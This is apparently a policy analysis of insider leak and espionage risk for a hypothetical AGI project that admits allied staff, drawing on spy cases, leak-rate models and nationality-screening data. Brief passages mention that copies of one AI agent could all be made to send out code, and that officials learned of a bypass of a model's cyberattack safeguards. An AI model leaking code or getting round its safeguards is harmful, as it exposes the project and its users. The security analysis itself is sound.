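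Prosecutors made further allegations in a filing on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They described hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, and said that many involved "what may be trade secrets". Alfozan had apparently sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. Prosecutors also said that he was often in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the period when he was recording. At least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3.

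Alfozan's lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and that he cooperated with investigators and gave them access to his phone. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

The evidence of spying is still thin. In the week before the 24 November bail hearing, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign government's agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing, a prosecutor said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, which is a weaker claim than theft. The judge, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors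 asked on 25 November for his return to custody, citing his Saudi ties, and that the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports his lawyer's response that he was obeying his release conditions and would not flee. The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Even if prosecutors prove everything in their filings, they would still need evidence that a Saudi official asked for or received the recordings. An engineer who planned to join a Saudi AI project might collect material to make himself more valuable there, much as Linwei Ding did with Google's files. Some of the contacts may also be innocent. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a well-known figure in Saudi technology circles, and the minister had attended a round table he hosted. But if the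 government's description is accurate, the careful organization of the recordings is harder to explain as tinkering.

OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights or source code. If the recordings are what prosecutors say, they would mostly reveal the company's plans and negotiating positions. A government buying services from OpenAI might want that information more than weights it lacked the chips to run.

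### The cases that never become public

These cases are known only because somebody noticed them, often by luck. Lalas spied for about 16 years before a Greek official's indiscreet remark exposed him. Aragoncillo drew attention to himself by helping an associate. More careful spies may never have been caught, so the known cases probably make spying by friendly governments look rarer and clumsier than it is.

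Detection doesn't always lead to a trial. A trial can expose the secrets the government wants to protect, and it embarrasses a country whose bases or votes Washington needs. Officials can instead ask a diplomat to leave, dismiss the employee or complain in private. When a case does end in a conviction, courts sometimes reduce the sentence later. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst who passed information to pro-Israel lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat, was sentenced in 2006 to more than 12 years in prison. In 2009, after he had cooperated with prosecutors, a judge replaced the prison term with ten months of community confinement.

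Invented numbers can show how much estimates of spying for friendly governments depend on detection and disclosure rates. Suppose investigators detect half of all insiders who spy for friendly governments, and half of the detected cases reach open court. Five public cases would then imply about 20 in total, because 5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 20. If investigators detect only a fifth, and only a quarter of those cases reach open court, the same five cases imply 100. The government can't know what fraction of these insiders it detects, and nobody outside the government knows what fraction of detected cases reach open court.

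Comparisons between allies have the same weakness. The public record contains few cases of Americans spying for Britain or Canada. Those governments may have less reason to spy, since Washington already shares so much intelligence with them, but American investigators may also watch them less closely or settle their cases more discreetly. A clean record should therefore count only slightly in an ally's favour.

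Counting investigations can also overstate how much an ally spies, because some investigations find no evidence of spying. In the late 1990s the FBI investigated David Tenenbaum, a Jewish engineer who worked for the US Army, on suspicion of spying for Israel. It found no evidence, and in 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had faced discrimination because of his religion.

The government's own files are the best remedy. Before accepting the offer, the decision-maker should ask the FBI and CIA for files on closed and unprosecuted cases involving this ally, including those that ended in a private complaint. Counterintelligence officers may resist because such files can reveal how they caught people. If the agencies report no such cases, the decision-maker should ask how thoroughly they looked.

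### What would make this ally spy

The known cases suggest that a friendly government is more likely to spy if it needs something it can't get openly, has a sympathetic insider and expects little punishment. Since these conditions come from those cases, they should fit them fairly well, but they are more useful if they can also distinguish allies that spy from those that don't.

In the known cases, the need is easy to identify. Israel wanted more intelligence on its enemies than Washington was giving it, South Korea has an obvious interest in its neighbours' militaries, and France had a computer company in trouble. But almost every government wants something that Washington withholds, and most aren't known to have spied on the United States. Sharing more doesn't reliably remove the motive either, since Israel was already receiving a great deal of American intelligence when it recruited Pollard.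 An ally's needs are probably a better guide to what it will take than to whether it will take anything.

An AGI project would give an ally an unusually strong motive to spy. If the ally believes that AGI will determine which countries are rich and secure, it won't want to depend on American permission to use it. The June 2026 directive that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models would add to that worry. The project could reduce the motive by promising the ally use of the finished model on agreed terms and by briefing its overseers honestly about progress. But that promise could be broken, so the ally might still want the weights as insurance, and giving it the weights would defeat the purpose of protecting them.

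In all five American cases, a sympathetic insider had ties of family, origin or belief to the country involved. Such ties are a weak predictor of spying, because millions of Americans have them and never spy. All five insiders were US citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would not have stopped any of them. In the example, the ally wouldn't need to look for a sympathetic American, because it would be sending 200 of its own people.

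Who chooses those 200 matters more. If the ally's defence ministry picks them, it can include intelligence officers from the start. If the project recruits them individually from the ally's universities and companies, the ally's intelligence service would have to approach them later, and some would refuse or report the approach. The project could also ask the ally for 400 names and choose 200 itself. This wouldn't stop a government that filled the longer list with its own officers, but it would make any one officer less likely to get a place. The ally may dislike this arrangement, but if it insists on placing a particular person in a particular job, that is a reason to examine the request more closely.

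Spies have been punished very differently from the governments they worked for. Pollard received a life sentence, but that didn't deter Kim or Aragoncillo, who began spying after it. Kadish, who was in his eighties by then, paid a fine. The governments mostly suffered only embarrassment. Israel apologised for the Pollard affair and disbanded the unit that ran him, and American aid continued. Aviem Sella, the Israeli air force officer who first recruited Pollard, never stood trial in the United States, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. A government that looked at this record would expect lenient treatment if caught. But nearly every ally can expect the same, so the record helps explain why spying on a friend carries little risk more than which allies do it.

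The project could discourage spying by writing a penalty into the agreement. If the ally's government were proven to have spied on the project, it might lose its oversight seats and have its 200 staff sent home. The threat has to be believable, and it becomes less believable as the project comes to depend on the ally. Washington could replace 200 staff in the second year, though slowly and at some expense. But if half the training compute were on the ally's territory, officials would be tempted to overlook a spy to keep the machines running.

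This evidence supports planning on the assumption that an ally with a capable intelligence service will collect whatever is valuable and easy to reach, though it doesn't give a probability that the ally will spy. Security staff could watch for the kind of mistake that exposed Lalas, such as an allied official knowing a test result before anyone has briefed him. They could also watch for visiting researchers who keep asking about compartments they don't work in, or an allied national laboratory that suddenly drops one line of research for the method the project has just found to work. Any of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A well-run operation might produce none of them, so a first year without warning signs wouldn't justify giving the ally wider access.

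## Estimating how leak risk grows with the number of people

Even if the ally's government has no plan to spy, its 200 staff are 200 more people who could leak a secret. A short formula gives the risk they add, given the leak rate, which is the chance that one person with access passes secrets out in one year. The leak rate is much harder to estimate, and two reasonable methods give answers that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

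### The formula

Call the leak rate p. The chance that one person keeps the secrets for a year is 1 − p. If everyone has the same leak rate, and one person's leaking doesn't make another's more likely, then the chance that N people all keep the secrets for t years is 1 − p multiplied by itself Nt times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), or about 1 − e^(−Npt) when p is small.

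The expected number of leaks is Npt. The example project has 2,000 staff for three years, or 6,000 person-years. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of leaks is 0.6 and the chance of at least one is 45 per cent.

When Npt is small, the chance of a leak is almost equal to Npt, so doubling the staff nearly doubles the risk. The curve then flattens, because a probability can't go above 1. At this leak rate, a project with 200 people would have a 5.8 per cent chance of a leak over three years. Adding 200 people to a project of 2,000 raises its chance by 3.2 percentage points, but adding them to a project of 10,000, which already has a 95 per cent chance, raises it by only 0.3 points.

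A leaky project still has reason to limit how many people it lets in, because later leaks can also do harm. The probability of at least one leak flattens as people are added, but the expected number of leaks doesn't, and 200 more people at the same leak rate always add 0.06 to it. The first leak is roughly all that matters if the thief gives a complete set of weights to the one rival that the project fears. But a second spy might take a different training method, or sell to a different country.

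### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

The best-known attempt to measure a leak rate comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked how long a huge hoax, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. He took three real scandals and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

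| Secret | People, at most | Years until exposure | Implied leak rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The example project's chance of a leak would be 2 per cent at the lowest of these rates and 77 per cent at the highest.

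Grimes's formula differs slightly from the usual one above. He works out the chance of at least one leak in a year and then treats that chance as the average number of leaks per year. That average can therefore never exceed one, so even the largest conspiracy takes at least about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. For a moon hoax involving 411,000 NASA employees, he gets 3.7 years, while the usual formula gives 1.8. The difference is small for the example project, where his formula gives 42 per cent instead of 45.

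The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after it appeared, a commenter on the journal's website pointed out that Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into an equation that assumes a constant one (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Some of his graphs therefore showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, even though a secret stays exposed once it is out. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. He said, correctly, that his conclusions stood because they relied on constant numbers of conspirators. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected version with essentially the same best-case leak rate.

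The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noted that the 30,000 people counted in the PRISM case are the National Security Agency's entire workforce, but the number who knew may have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate 100 times higher, about 4 in 10,000. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that the data include only secrets that came out, and that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, had published their results in medical journals.

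Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts, which lower the estimated leak rate, so that his argument that big hoaxes fail wouldn't depend on assuming that people are indiscreet. A security officer needs to err toward a high rate, because a low one makes the project look safer. Grimes also used only secrets that had been exposed, which pushes the estimate up, so even his lowest figure isn't a reliable minimum.

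Exposure also differs from espionage. Whistleblowers want the public to know, often because they think their colleagues are doing wrong, while spies need their leak to stay secret. More than 500,000 people contributed to the Manhattan Project, according to the National Park Service, and the public didn't learn about the bomb until August 1945. The secret held by Grimes's standard, even though the Soviet Union had been receiving reports from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

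### Two estimates from actual spies

One way to estimate the leak rate for espionage is to divide the number of known spies by the number of people with clearances. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, counted 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Suppose that an average of 3 million people held clearances over those 69 years. The leak rate is then

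209 ÷ (3,000,000 × 69) ≈ 1 in a million per year.

The 3 million is a round assumption, but using 2 million or 5 million instead would only change the answer to 1.5 or 0.6 in a million. Some of the 209 had no clearance, and some never managed to pass anything on, which inflates the estimate. But the count leaves out undetected and undisclosed cases. If only one case in 20 became public, the rate would be about 1 in 50,000.

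The denominator is a bigger problem because it includes many people with clearances who know little that a foreign service would pay for. Nobody tries to recruit most of them, whereas staff on an AGI project would be among the most attractive targets in the world.

Los Alamos is closer to that situation. Washington Examiner's *Identity of fourth Soviet spy who stole US atomic secrets revealed* names the four known Soviet spies there as Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. If the laboratory had about 2,000 technical staff, who stayed for an average of two years, the leak rate is

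4 ÷ (2,000 × 2) = 1 in 1,000 per year.

This figure also depends on whom one counts. Dividing the same four spies by all 500,000 people on the Manhattan Project, again for two years each, gives 1 in 250,000 per person per year. That is too low for the laboratory, since most of the 500,000 built or ran factories without knowing their purpose.

The number of known spies has also grown. The public knew of only Fuchs and Greenglass until 1995, as Klehr and Haynes (2019) point out in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, so this calculation would have given half the present rate in 1990. The FBI learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, but his story stayed in classified files until Klehr and Haynes found it more than 60 years later, so there may be a fifth spy who is still unknown.

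Los Alamos resembles an AGI project in the value of its secret and the speed of its hiring. But several of its spies were communists who believed in the Soviet Union, which was then a US ally, and fewer AI researchers are likely to feel that way about China. Los Alamos is also famous partly because spies got in, so choosing it as the model biases the estimate upward. The true rate for a well-guarded project probably lies between the two estimates, but that range is very wide. The 1 in 10,000 used for the example project is a working assumption from within it.

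### What the British Mission can tell us

The same history is a weak basis for a separate leak rate for allies, because that rate would rest on one case. Britain sent about 24 scientists to Los Alamos as the British Mission, and one of them, Fuchs, was a spy whom British officials had cleared. That is about 4 per cent, which sounds alarming next to the three known spies among roughly 2,000 others.

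But one spy in a sample of 24 gives only a very imprecise estimate of the underlying share of spies. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 21 per cent. At the lower limit, a group of 24 would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing any spies, and at the upper limit it would have the same chance of containing at most one. For the ally's 200 staff, the interval implies an average of anywhere from 0.2 to 42 spies.

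The rate for everyone else at the laboratory, about 0.15 per cent, falls just inside the interval. So the British scientists may have been no riskier than their American colleagues, or they may have been more than 100 times riskier. People also tend to single out the British Mission because Fuchs was in it, which further weakens the evidence of a difference.

### The example project with and without allies

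The table gives the chance of at least one leak over three years. The last column assumes that allied staff leak at five times the American rate, which is an invented figure.

| Leak rate per year | 2,000 Americans | Plus 200 allied staff, same rate | Plus 200 allied staff, five times the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 48% | 59% |
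| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Adding allied staff noticeably changes the risk of a leak only when the leak rate is in the middle of the range. If the rate is 1 in a million, the project is fairly safe with or without them. If it is 1 in 1,000, the project will almost certainly leak even without them, and the decision-maker should focus on lowering the leak rate rather than on whether to admit allied staff.

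The formula also implies that adding 200 allied staff who leak at the same rate as everyone else can't raise this project's chance of a leak by more than about 3.5 percentage points, whatever that rate is. If they leak at five times the rate of everyone else, the maximum increase is about 15 points. Both maximums occur at leak rates a little above 1 in 10,000, so the working assumption gives close to the largest increase that allied staff could cause.

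Comparing the enlarged project with one of 2,000 Americans slightly overstates the risk of hiring from the ally. If the project needs 200 more people, hiring Americans would also raise its risk, from 45 to 48 per cent. Hiring foreigners adds to that only if they are more likely to leak, and at five times the American rate the risk would be 59 per cent. If the 200 foreigners replaced Americans instead, the risk would stay at 45 per cent if they leaked at the same rate and rise to 57 per cent if they leaked at five times that rate.

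### Relaxing the assumptions

**Access is unequal.** The formula counts a cook and a chief scientist as one person each. The Los Alamos laboratory considers Fuchs by far its most damaging wartime spy, but a headcount treats him the same as Seborer, a young army technician. A better method does the calculation separately for each secret and counts only the people who can reach it. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 staff can reach the model weights. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance that one of them leaks the weights within three years is 3 per cent. The 200 allied staff add nothing to that figure if they cannot reach the weights. At the same rate, the project could give about 170 people access to any one secret and keep its three-year leak risk below 5 per cent.

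For secrets that people can memorize, the count should include people who have left the project. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 staff leave each year, the project replaces them, and former staff leak at the same rate as current ones. Former staff would then add 1,800 person-years over three years and raise the risk to 54 per cent, a bigger increase than the allied staff would cause at the ordinary rate.

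**Leaks come in clusters.** Spies recruit people they know. Julius Rosenberg, who ran a Soviet spy ring, recruited his brother-in-law, Greenglass. Of the recruited spies in Herbig's study of Americans who began spying after 1990, 40 per cent were recruited by family or friends. With an ally, the main worry is that its government could plant multiple agents through a single decision.

For the same expected number of leaks, clustering lowers the chance of having any leak but makes the bad case worse. If the 200 allied staff leak independently at five times the ordinary rate, they would produce 0.3 expected leaks, and the chance of at least one leak from any source is 59 per cent. If the same 0.3 comes instead from a 3 per cent chance that the ally plants ten agents, all of whom succeed, the chance of at least one leak falls to 47 per cent. But in the bad case the project has ten spies, perhaps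 in ten different teams. Admitting 100 people instead of 200 wouldn't help much, because the ally could still place its agents among them. The leak formula is unsuited to this danger, so the decision-maker has to go back to judging the ally's intentions.

**Allied governments' offices add to the risk.** The 20 overseers will have deputies, advisers and people who run their computers. If each overseer shares what they learn with ten others, the oversight seats expose the project's plans to as many extra people as the 200 staff would. Each government also has buildings and networks that an adversary can break into, however many people are involved. Suppose the office where an allied government keeps project documents has a 2 per cent chance of being penetrated each year. Over three years, that adds as much risk as 200 ordinary staff. With eight allied governments, as in Forethought's proposal,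 the total risk would rise from 45 to 66 per cent, even if none of them supplied any engineers. Leaks from those offices would mostly be of plans and test results, since overseers don't need the weights.

**AI agents may replace some of the staff.** Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its systems in May. In September it said Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the research work. They don't show that a laboratory can already manage with fewer people, but a project that starts in a year or two might be able to.

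If agents let the example project halve its American staff to 1,000, the risk of a leak by staff would fall to 26 per cent. The same 200 allied staff would then add more to that risk. They would raise it to 30 per cent if they leaked at the ordinary rate, and to 45 per cent at five times that rate, the same risk as with the original 2,000 Americans alone. The smaller project could also do without the allied staff more easily.

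The agents add their own leak risk, and the formula should treat them as one system with its own chance of failure rather than as extra people. Thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a way to make one copy send out code can probably do it with the rest. An engineer who directs a hundred agents may also be able to search far more code than the job requires. When the project counts who can reach a secret, it should include anyone whose agents can open the files.

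## Using nationality to screen staff

A rule that a project hire only Americans is worth having only if the people it keeps out are more likely to leak and the project can manage without them. It might be the simplest way to lower the project's leak rate, because security staff can check citizenship in minutes, whereas a full background investigation takes months.

Public debate often confuses three groups. Foreign nationals are people who aren't US citizens, including permanent residents who have lived in the country for decades. Naturalised citizens were born foreign and became Americans later. The third group is people who were born American but have close ties abroad, such as a parent in Seoul or a business in Dubai. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, are both foreign nationals with permanent residence. Jonathan Pollard,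 who spied for Israel, was born in Texas.

### What US rules allow

Under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, only US citizens can hold a security clearance. One reason is that foreign nationals may owe loyalty to another government. Another is that American investigators have trouble checking the background of someone who has lived abroad. The rule also excludes permanent residents who came to the United States as children, though the second reason hardly applies to them.

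An agency that badly needs a foreign national's expertise can grant a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance. It lets the person see classified information for one project, up to the Secret level, and only if the government could release that information to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the person's last ten years. The authorization doesn't cover nuclear weapon data or most intelligence. Agency heads can make exceptions to some of these limits, and a president could rewrite the underlying executive order.

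In the example project, such an authorization might suit an allied engineer who works on the power supply, but it would be almost useless to a researcher if the project classified its training methods as Top Secret.

Naturalised citizens can hold any clearance. The officials who decide, called adjudicators, follow Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect in 2017. Two of its 13 guidelines deal with foreign ties:

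- **Foreign influence** covers relatives, friends, property and business interests abroad. They count against an applicant if they create a heightened risk that someone could pressure or exploit the person. Adjudicators consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans for secrets.
- **Foreign preference** covers actions that suggest the applicant puts another country first, such as taking a post in its government. Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but hiding it might.

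Suppose two naturalised engineers apply to the project. One has a retired mother in Toronto, and the other has weekly phone calls with a brother who works in a Chinese ministry. The same guideline covers both, but the first would probably get a clearance and the second might not. An engineer born in Ohio whose wife's brother worked in that ministry would face similar questions.

The guidelines work only if adjudicators know about a person's foreign ties. Herbig describes Benjamin Bishop, a retired American officer who worked as a military contractor in Hawaii and held a Top Secret clearance. At 59 he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and gave her secrets about war plans and missile defence. He had to report foreign contacts, but on the forms he changed her name to a masculine version. He was sentenced to more than seven years in prison.

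### Americans who spied, 1947–2015

Herbig's study from PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, covers 209 Americans and relies mostly on public records such as press reports and court papers. Herbig deliberately excluded foreign nationals, even those who worked with an American in the data. The study therefore can't show whether foreign nationals are riskier than citizens, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

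In the data, naturalised citizens made up 15 of the 68 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 1979 (22 per cent), 12 of the 74 who began in the 1980s (16 per cent), and 23 of the 67 who began in 1990 or later (34 per cent). Chance could easily explain the increase since the first period, but not the increase since the 1980s. The latter is also partly due to a fall in the number of US-born spies, from 62 to 44, after a decade in which many young servicemen had tried to sell secrets.

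Divided loyalties also became a more common motive, playing a part in about a quarter of cases in the first two periods and 45 per cent in the third. When an earlier edition of the study found a similar trend, Joel Brenner, then a senior US counterintelligence official, said that dual loyalty hadn't been a problem on such a scale since the American Revolution, according to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*.

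That remark rests on small numbers. In Herbig's last period, 13 of the 30 people with divided loyalties were born in the United States. The number of US-born spies with business or professional connections abroad also rose, from 6 in the 1980s to 19 after 1990. A project that considered only birthplace would miss much of the change.

The definition of spying widened over the same years. "Classic" espionage, in which someone passes defence secrets to a foreign government, fell from 95 per cent of cases in the 1980s to 78 per cent after 1990. Herbig attributes this to the authorities increasingly treating leaks, illegal exports and similar offences as espionage. If naturalised citizens are more likely to face export charges, their share of cases would rise even if nobody's loyalty had changed.

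### A wider count that includes foreigners

Nowrasteh (2021) compiled a larger list in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration. He counted 1,485 people whom the authorities identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. The list covers theft from companies as well as from the government, and it includes some people who were still awaiting trial.

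More than half of them, 815 people, had broken arms export laws. Many weren't spies in the ordinary sense. For example, 281 of the arms cases benefited people in Mexico, probably drug cartels. The table shows the results without the arms cases.

| Cases counted | Total | Born abroad | Born in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 1,485 | 890 (60%) | 583 (39%) |
| Without arms-export cases | 670 | 374 (56%) | 296 (44%) |
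| – of which commercial | 396 | 239 (60%) | 157 (40%) |
| – of which against the government | 274 | 135 (49%) | 139 (51%) |

(Nowrasteh couldn't establish where 12 of the 1,485 were born.)

China is the most common foreign birthplace, with 184 people in the full list and 121 without the arms cases. Excluding those cases, Iran is second with 60, followed by Taiwan with 27 and Russia with 19. The number of China-born people identified rose from 17 between 1990 and 2003 to 167 between 2004 and 2019. The share of spies born in the United States was 39 per cent over the whole period and 36 per cent from 2004 on, so the foreign-born share grew only slightly.

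Nowrasteh sorts people by birthplace, not citizenship. A Chinese student on a visa and a Chinese-born American who has held a clearance for 30 years both count as foreign-born. His totals therefore show little about whether the project should exclude foreign nationals.

His figures on ancestry are more useful for judging citizens with foreign ties. Five of the US-born spies, or 0.9 per cent, were of Chinese descent, while US-born Chinese Americans were about 1.1 per cent of the US population. Five is a small number, but these figures don't support suspecting citizens because of their ancestry. Of the people who spied for China, 58 were white Americans born in the United States.

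Both studies include John Reece Roth, an American physics professor who let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on drone research for the US Air Force. The contract barred foreign nationals from the technology, and Roth had been warned. He went to prison for four years. His offence was partly breaking a nationality rule, so these datasets aren't wholly independent evidence that such rules are needed.

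### A share of spies is not a rate

Nowrasteh also estimates that the yearly chance of being identified as a spy was 1 in 2.2 million for people born abroad and 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the United States. The ratio is nearly six, or nearly five without the arms cases.

People born in China and Iran account for much of this difference, so we can't infer from it that allied staff would leak five times as often as Americans. Without the arms cases and everyone born in those two countries, the ratio for other foreign-born people falls to about 2.6. People born in Britain, Japan, Canada and France were less likely to appear on the list than people born in the United States, although those born in South Korea were about six times more likely.

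These ratios also depend heavily on the population used as the denominator. Nowrasteh adds foreign visitors to foreign-born residents, so a tourist who visits for a week counts as much as an engineer who spends a year in a laboratory. This makes countries that send many tourists look safe. The census counted about 20 million foreign-born residents in 1990, and there were about 45 million by 2019. Dividing by residents alone, at an average of 34 million, would raise the overall ratio from about 6 to about 11.

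Comparing how often foreign-born and US-born staff steal secrets requires knowing how many of each had access to something worth stealing, and nobody has published those numbers. In the commercial cases, excluding arms exports, 60 per cent of the spies were born abroad. If only a fifth of the people with access to valuable company secrets were born abroad, foreign-born staff would be six times as likely to steal as their US-born colleagues. If half were, they would be 1.5 times as likely, and if 60 per cent were, there would be no difference. The project would need to know the foreign-born share among people with its own kind of access, and immigrants make up a far larger share of staff at American technology companies than of the country as a whole.

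Investigators' choices affect the counts too. Nowrasteh notes that prosecutors may ignore or quietly expel spies from friendly countries. France has one of the lowest rates on his list, although Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, has called French commercial espionage a big problem. For China, the counts may instead be too high. Andrew Chongseh Kim, in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), found that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. Kim cautions that a failure to convict doesn't prove innocence, and that real differences in offending may explain some of the gap in who is charged.

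### Even a fivefold risk leaves nearly everyone innocent

If the ally's 200 staff leak at five times the American rate, we would expect 0.3 leaks over three years, as calculated earlier. That means a 74 per cent chance that none of the 200 leaks anything and a 22 per cent chance that exactly one does. Even if both leak rates were ten times higher, we would expect only about 3 leakers, so someone who treated each of the 200 as a likely spy would be wrong about roughly 197 of them.

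Adding a test makes little difference. An interview that caught 90 per cent of leakers and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent people would probably be better than any real method. Used on the 200, it would flag about 10 innocent people and, on average, 0.27 leakers, so about 97 per cent of the people who failed it would be innocent.

This is a strong argument against punishing people because of their nationality, but a weaker one against a hiring rule. The project can prefer someone else without believing that an applicant is a spy. If the fivefold rate were real, hiring 200 Americans instead of the 200 allied staff would reduce the chance of a leak from 59 to 48 per cent, and a decision-maker might reasonably want that reduction. The value of the rule depends on whether the higher rate is real for this ally and on how good the replacements would be.

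### What a ban would cost

The frontier developers don't publish the citizenship of their staff, so the best evidence of how much talent a ban would exclude is indirect. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

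Neither figure measures citizenship. Many of these researchers have probably become US citizens, and some Americans earn their first degrees abroad. A ban on foreign nationals would therefore remove fewer people than the figures suggest, while a ban on everyone born abroad could remove most of a leading team.

Suppose that 400 of the project's 2,000 staff are researchers, and that 120 of those researchers are foreign nationals who leak at five times the ordinary rate. Replacing them with Americans would lower the three-year chance of a leak from 52 to 45 per cent, but the project would lose 30 per cent of its current researchers. If the foreign nationals leaked no more than anyone else, replacing them would not reduce the risk at all. The project would lose much less by replacing foreign nationals who run the canteen or write routine software, for a similar reduction in risk.

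The Manhattan Project accepted the security risks of employing foreign-born scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. The government had stopped classing Italians as enemy aliens only two months earlier. Emilio Segrè, another Italian, led the group at Los Alamos whose measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb wouldn't work and forced the laboratory to change the design. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, was born in Germany and became an American citizen in 1941.

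General Leslie Groves, the project's head, was suspicious of some of these men. In 1942 he drafted an order to intern Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the effort, but the Secretary of War refused to sign it. Groves had Szilard followed anyway and found no evidence of spying.

Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, only Klaus Fuchs was born abroad. David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer all came from New York. A ban on foreign nationals would have kept out Fuchs, a naturalised Briton, along with Fermi and Segrè, but not the other three spies. However, Fuchs was the most damaging of the four, so the ban might still have been justified on security grounds alone. The better argument against it is that without the émigrés, the bomb might not have been ready before the war ended.

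Excluding foreign staff could also help an AGI project's rivals. If the project grew out of existing companies, their foreign staff would already know many of its methods. Excluding them would protect the project's later discoveries but not what they had already learned, and some of them would take that knowledge to rivals. They may be less likely to go to China than people fear. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. But those researchers chose to stay in a country that let them work, and staff excluded from the project might choose differently.

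### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government has tried a nationality ban on frontier AI. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

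The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other companies that checking who logs in wouldn't be enough to comply with such an order, because a foreign employee might also reach a barred model through an internal tool that automatically sends it requests.

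The stated concern was about misuse of Fable 5 and had little to do with spies on the staff. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company said the technique had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented, since Commerce normally uses such letters to restrict dealings with particular foreign parties.

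The first relief came on 26 June, when a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter didn't mention Fable 5. By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export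 controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

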